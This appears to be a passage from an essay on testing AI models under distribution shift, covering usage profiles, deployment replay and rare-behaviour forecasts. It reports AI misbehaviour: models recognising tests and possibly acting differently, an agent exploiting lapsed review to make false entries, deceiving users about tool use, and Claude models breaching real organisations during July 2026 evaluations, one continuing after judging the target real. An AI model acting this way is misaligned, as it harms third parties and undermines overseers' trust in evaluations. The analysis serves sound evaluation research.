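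The simulation was more useful for comparing versions of an agent. It ranked the best and worst of four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. One version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. Developers could reasonably use such a test to choose between versions, although four is a small sample. However, a score that can be off by 0.12 does not establish a limit on the failure rate in use.

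### What people ask an open chat assistant

Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude. Software assigns each sampled conversation to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic designed the Index to study AI's effect on the economy, but the share of conversations assigned to each task is also an operational profile, and comparing editions shows how much that profile has drifted.

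*Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), compares February 2026 with November 2025. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, which shows changes within a week. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in 2025, and Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* gives the study's figures for two successive years.

| Share of use | Before | After | Period |
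|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations, Claude.ai | 35% | 42% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Coursework, Claude.ai | 19% | 12% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 24% | 19% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Personal conversations, Claude chat and Cowork | About 35% | Just under 50% | Weekday to weekend |
| Use unrelated to work, ChatGPT | 53% | 73% | June 2024 to June 2025 |

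If every conversation is personal, coursework or work, the share of work stayed at 46% between the two editions, and the total variation distance between the two mixes is 7 percentage points, or 2.3 points a month. The change from a weekday to the weekend is about twice as large, so a test set collected on a Tuesday doesn't represent Saturday's use. Developers can account for this weekly cycle by sampling whole weeks. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, which are temporary, but also reports that growing sign-ups brought more casual users, who may stay.

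A single topic's share of conversations can change much faster. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anyone who tests on May conversations therefore needs to allow for a density ratio of at least 8 for tax questions in April.

Over the three broad categories, by contrast, the density ratio seems too small to matter. The personal share grew by a factor of 1.2, so an error rate of 0.1% would rise to at most 0.12% if within-class invariance held. But that invariance is hard to believe for a category that includes both recipes and medical questions.

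A finer list seems to do better, since almost all the O*NET tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples. The missing mass of tasks, in the sense used for pilot runs, is therefore small. But O*NET describes jobs that people do, so it has no separate entry for a new use that no worker has ever been paid for. This makes the small missing mass weaker evidence than it would be if reviewers had added a class whenever none fit.

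### What the categories miss

Anthropic's figures suggest that within-class invariance fails even for narrow categories. In the March edition, Claude judged conversations successful more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap between these users and newer ones was about 5 percentage points overall and about 3 points among users with the same narrowly defined task. Long-standing users may have learned to write better requests, or they may have been different from the start. Either way, an influx of new users could lower the success rate within every category even if each category's share stayed the same.

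Usage shares also don't show how long the tasks are. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If people start to hand over whole projects instead of single functions, "writing software" may keep the same share of usage while its tasks become much harder.

The June edition measures such a change by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same kind of work, and one third because they ask for different outputs, so an analyst who counted only the outputs would miss most of it. When the output is a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation takes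 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

New products also change the counts. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, which the Index labels as distinct tasks, so the profile can change even if the work does not. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the ChatGPT series to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, the data will show less programming even if they do more of it.

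Anthropic and OpenAI collect these data to study the economy. As Lin and colleagues argue about data from self-driving cars, accurate records can fail to support a claim they were not collected for. A safety engineer would want to group conversations by what makes a model fail, which may have little to do with their subject.

### Replaying past conversations

A company that keeps past conversations can do without categories and use the conversations themselves as a test set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with successive versions of GPT-5:

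1. They took a random sample of past conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, they applied the same count to real conversations with the new model.

This produced 60 forecasts over three releases, most of them within a factor of 2 to 5 of the true rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The replay did better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. The replay is therefore most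 useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the test software were the same in both runs, so any difference between the results came from a change in what users wrote. That change caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the test software and the real service.

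The factor of 2.5 is the kind of allowance that developers can otherwise get only from past sites. It covers every change in the users' messages, including changes that fit no category, and it applies directly to the rate of misbehaviour. However, it comes from a single change of model, which by the rank argument supports only a 50% claim about the next change. The 20 categories do not count as 20 independent changes because they share the same users. The sample also left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

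Outsiders cannot see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat conversations were older and came from other users, but they were still good enough for rough estimates of how common a known misbehaviour is.

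### From a small test to a large deployment

Even a large replay can miss rare failures. If a million test messages produce no failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million. ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and at that volume the limit would still allow over 7,500 failures a day.

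In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A single test of a query with a p of 0.1% will usually produce no harmful answer, but measuring p shows that the query is riskier than one with a p of 0.001%.

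Jones and colleagues take the ten test queries with the highest p and convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger set. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect it here but cannot guarantee it.

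For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase lowers it by another quarter:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Forecast of p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
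| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

As with repeated attacks, small risks can add up over many queries, so at least one harmful answer may be likely even if no single query has a high p.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of query-set sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with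 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They are helpful for deciding where to look, but they are too low too often to serve as upper limits in a safety case.

All these results depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave distribution shift to later work. A limit on the density ratio would extend their forecast to shifted queries. If the ratio is at most M, queries above any given level of risk are at most M times as common in deployment as in the test. The forecast for n deployment queries is then at most the forecast for M · n test queries. With an M of 10, the forecast for 100,000 queries rises from 2.1% to at most 5.4%, the table's value for a million.

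The correction is mild because the risk grows slowly with the number of queries. But it requires a finite M, and Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Agents with tools

An agent is harder to replay because each tool's response depends on the state of the world. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to rerun an agent's past work. One gives a new model the recorded tool outputs. The other runs the agent on live systems again, where the results differ because the world has changed.

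Recorded tool outputs are usable only while the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one. If it has an independent 1% chance of making a different call at each step, 87% of runs will have diverged from the recording after 200 steps. A live rerun avoids this problem, but Williams and colleagues warn that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

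They therefore had another language model generate the missing tool responses. This simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. They tested it on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with the coding agent. A judging model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, picked the simulated one as real in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find differences.

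Even a perfect simulator would start from the tasks people gave the previous agent. People may give a more capable agent longer tasks and more access. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in a model's capabilities. The operator can at least limit which accounts the agent may open, how much it may spend and how many steps it may take before a person checks its work. These limits define the task again, as a gate does for a narrower system.

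### Same inputs, new opportunities

Suppose a company's agent has recorded invoices for a year while an accountant checked every entry, and the accountant then stops checking. The invoices and instructions look the same as before, but a false entry would now go unnoticed. This is sometimes called high-level distribution shift. The agent remains competent because the basic structure of the work is unchanged. But its opportunities differ from those in training, and it may use its competence in ways that did not appear in any test. In a milder case, an agent that learned to increase sales may keep doing so after the product turns out to be harmful.

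Some of these opportunities belong on the list of operating conditions. The company knows which payments the agent can make and who is supposed to review them, so testers can vary both. Other changes leave no record, such as a reviewer who still approves each entry but no longer reads it. Comparing invoices cannot detect either kind of change.

A common objection is that a model's behaviour can change even if its environment doesn't. As the model becomes more capable during training, it may discover an option that was there from the beginning. This discovery changes which inputs the model gets wrong but not how often each input occurs, so no limit on the inputs can rule it out.

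The objection is right, so a bound on distribution shift applies to only one model. Developers have to repeat the error measurements for every new version, even if its use hasn't changed. The objection is weaker once a model has stopped learning, but an operator can still make the model more capable by giving it better tools, a memory of earlier sessions or more time to work. Each of these changes also requires new measurements.

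Describing a problem as "distribution shift" is useful when the analyst names the change, such as "nobody checks payments below £500", because testers can then create that condition. If the analysis stops at the label, critics can fairly object that it is uninformative, since everything in the real world changes all the time.

### Models that can recognise a test

If a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave well only in tests. An engineer might match the topics, languages and lengths of test conversations to real ones and still learn little about how the model behaves in real use, because its behaviour depends on some other difference between the two.

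Williams and colleagues measured this difference by having GPT-5.2 classify complete records of its own earlier work as tests or real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

These percentages give a minimum for the distribution shift, because the total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference in any event's probability under them. Being classified as a test is one such event, so the distance between these evaluations and real use is at least 98.9% − 5.4%, or 93.5 percentage points.

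The density ratio is just as bad. The model classified at most 1.1% of the evaluation records as real use, compared with 94.6% of the real conversations, so inputs it classifies as real are at least 86 times as common in use as in the evaluations. If a model misbehaves only on such inputs, an error rate of 0.1% in the evaluations is compatible with one of 8.6% in use. If it classifies every input in an evaluation as a test, the error rate there puts no limit on the error rate in use.

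Replayed conversations are much harder to distinguish from real use. The share that GPT-5.2 classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share in real use, so it was at most 14%. At least 86% of replayed conversations therefore looked real, and the density ratio for conversations that look real is at most 1.1. A bound on total variation would be stronger, because it would limit how well any model could separate tests from real use. Nobody has such a bound for chat, and a later model may notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

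A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on it. In two groups of alignment evaluations, which look for deception and similar behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Williams and colleagues also found that such reasoning was more often judged to affect decisions in these evaluations than in replayed conversations. However, the written reasoning may be incomplete, so recognising a test could affect a model's behaviour even when the reasoning does not mention it.

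### The test incidents of July 2026

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that asked them to find hidden information in fictional computer networks. The company said that it had told the models they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had left them connected (Financial Express, *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*).

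"The system cannot reach the internet" is a support bound, and here it was false, which put every test result and safety precaution that relied on it in doubt. The instruction to the models repeated the assumption. This made matters worse because the models' task was to attack parts of the exercise, and real systems looked like parts of the exercise.

The models responded differently when the evidence began to contradict the instruction. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one model stopped after concluding that the system it had entered was real. Another eventually recognised that its target was probably real but continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign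 of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The configuration error was clearly the main cause, but one model continued where another in the same position stopped, which is a reason not to attribute everything to the error.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of missing all six. The overall rate, about 1 in 23,500, is also a poor measure of how the models behave once connected to the internet, because the relevant denominator is the number of runs with that access. Four of the six runs concerned the same organisation, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

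The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic discovered all three on 24 July. Two of the organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth case.

The assumption would have been easy to check. Before each run, software inside the test environment can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. A check at the start would miss a connection that opens later, so a separate system also has to block and record outgoing traffic throughout the run. Anthropic now plans to check its outside testing partners' infrastructure more strictly and monitor the records more closely.
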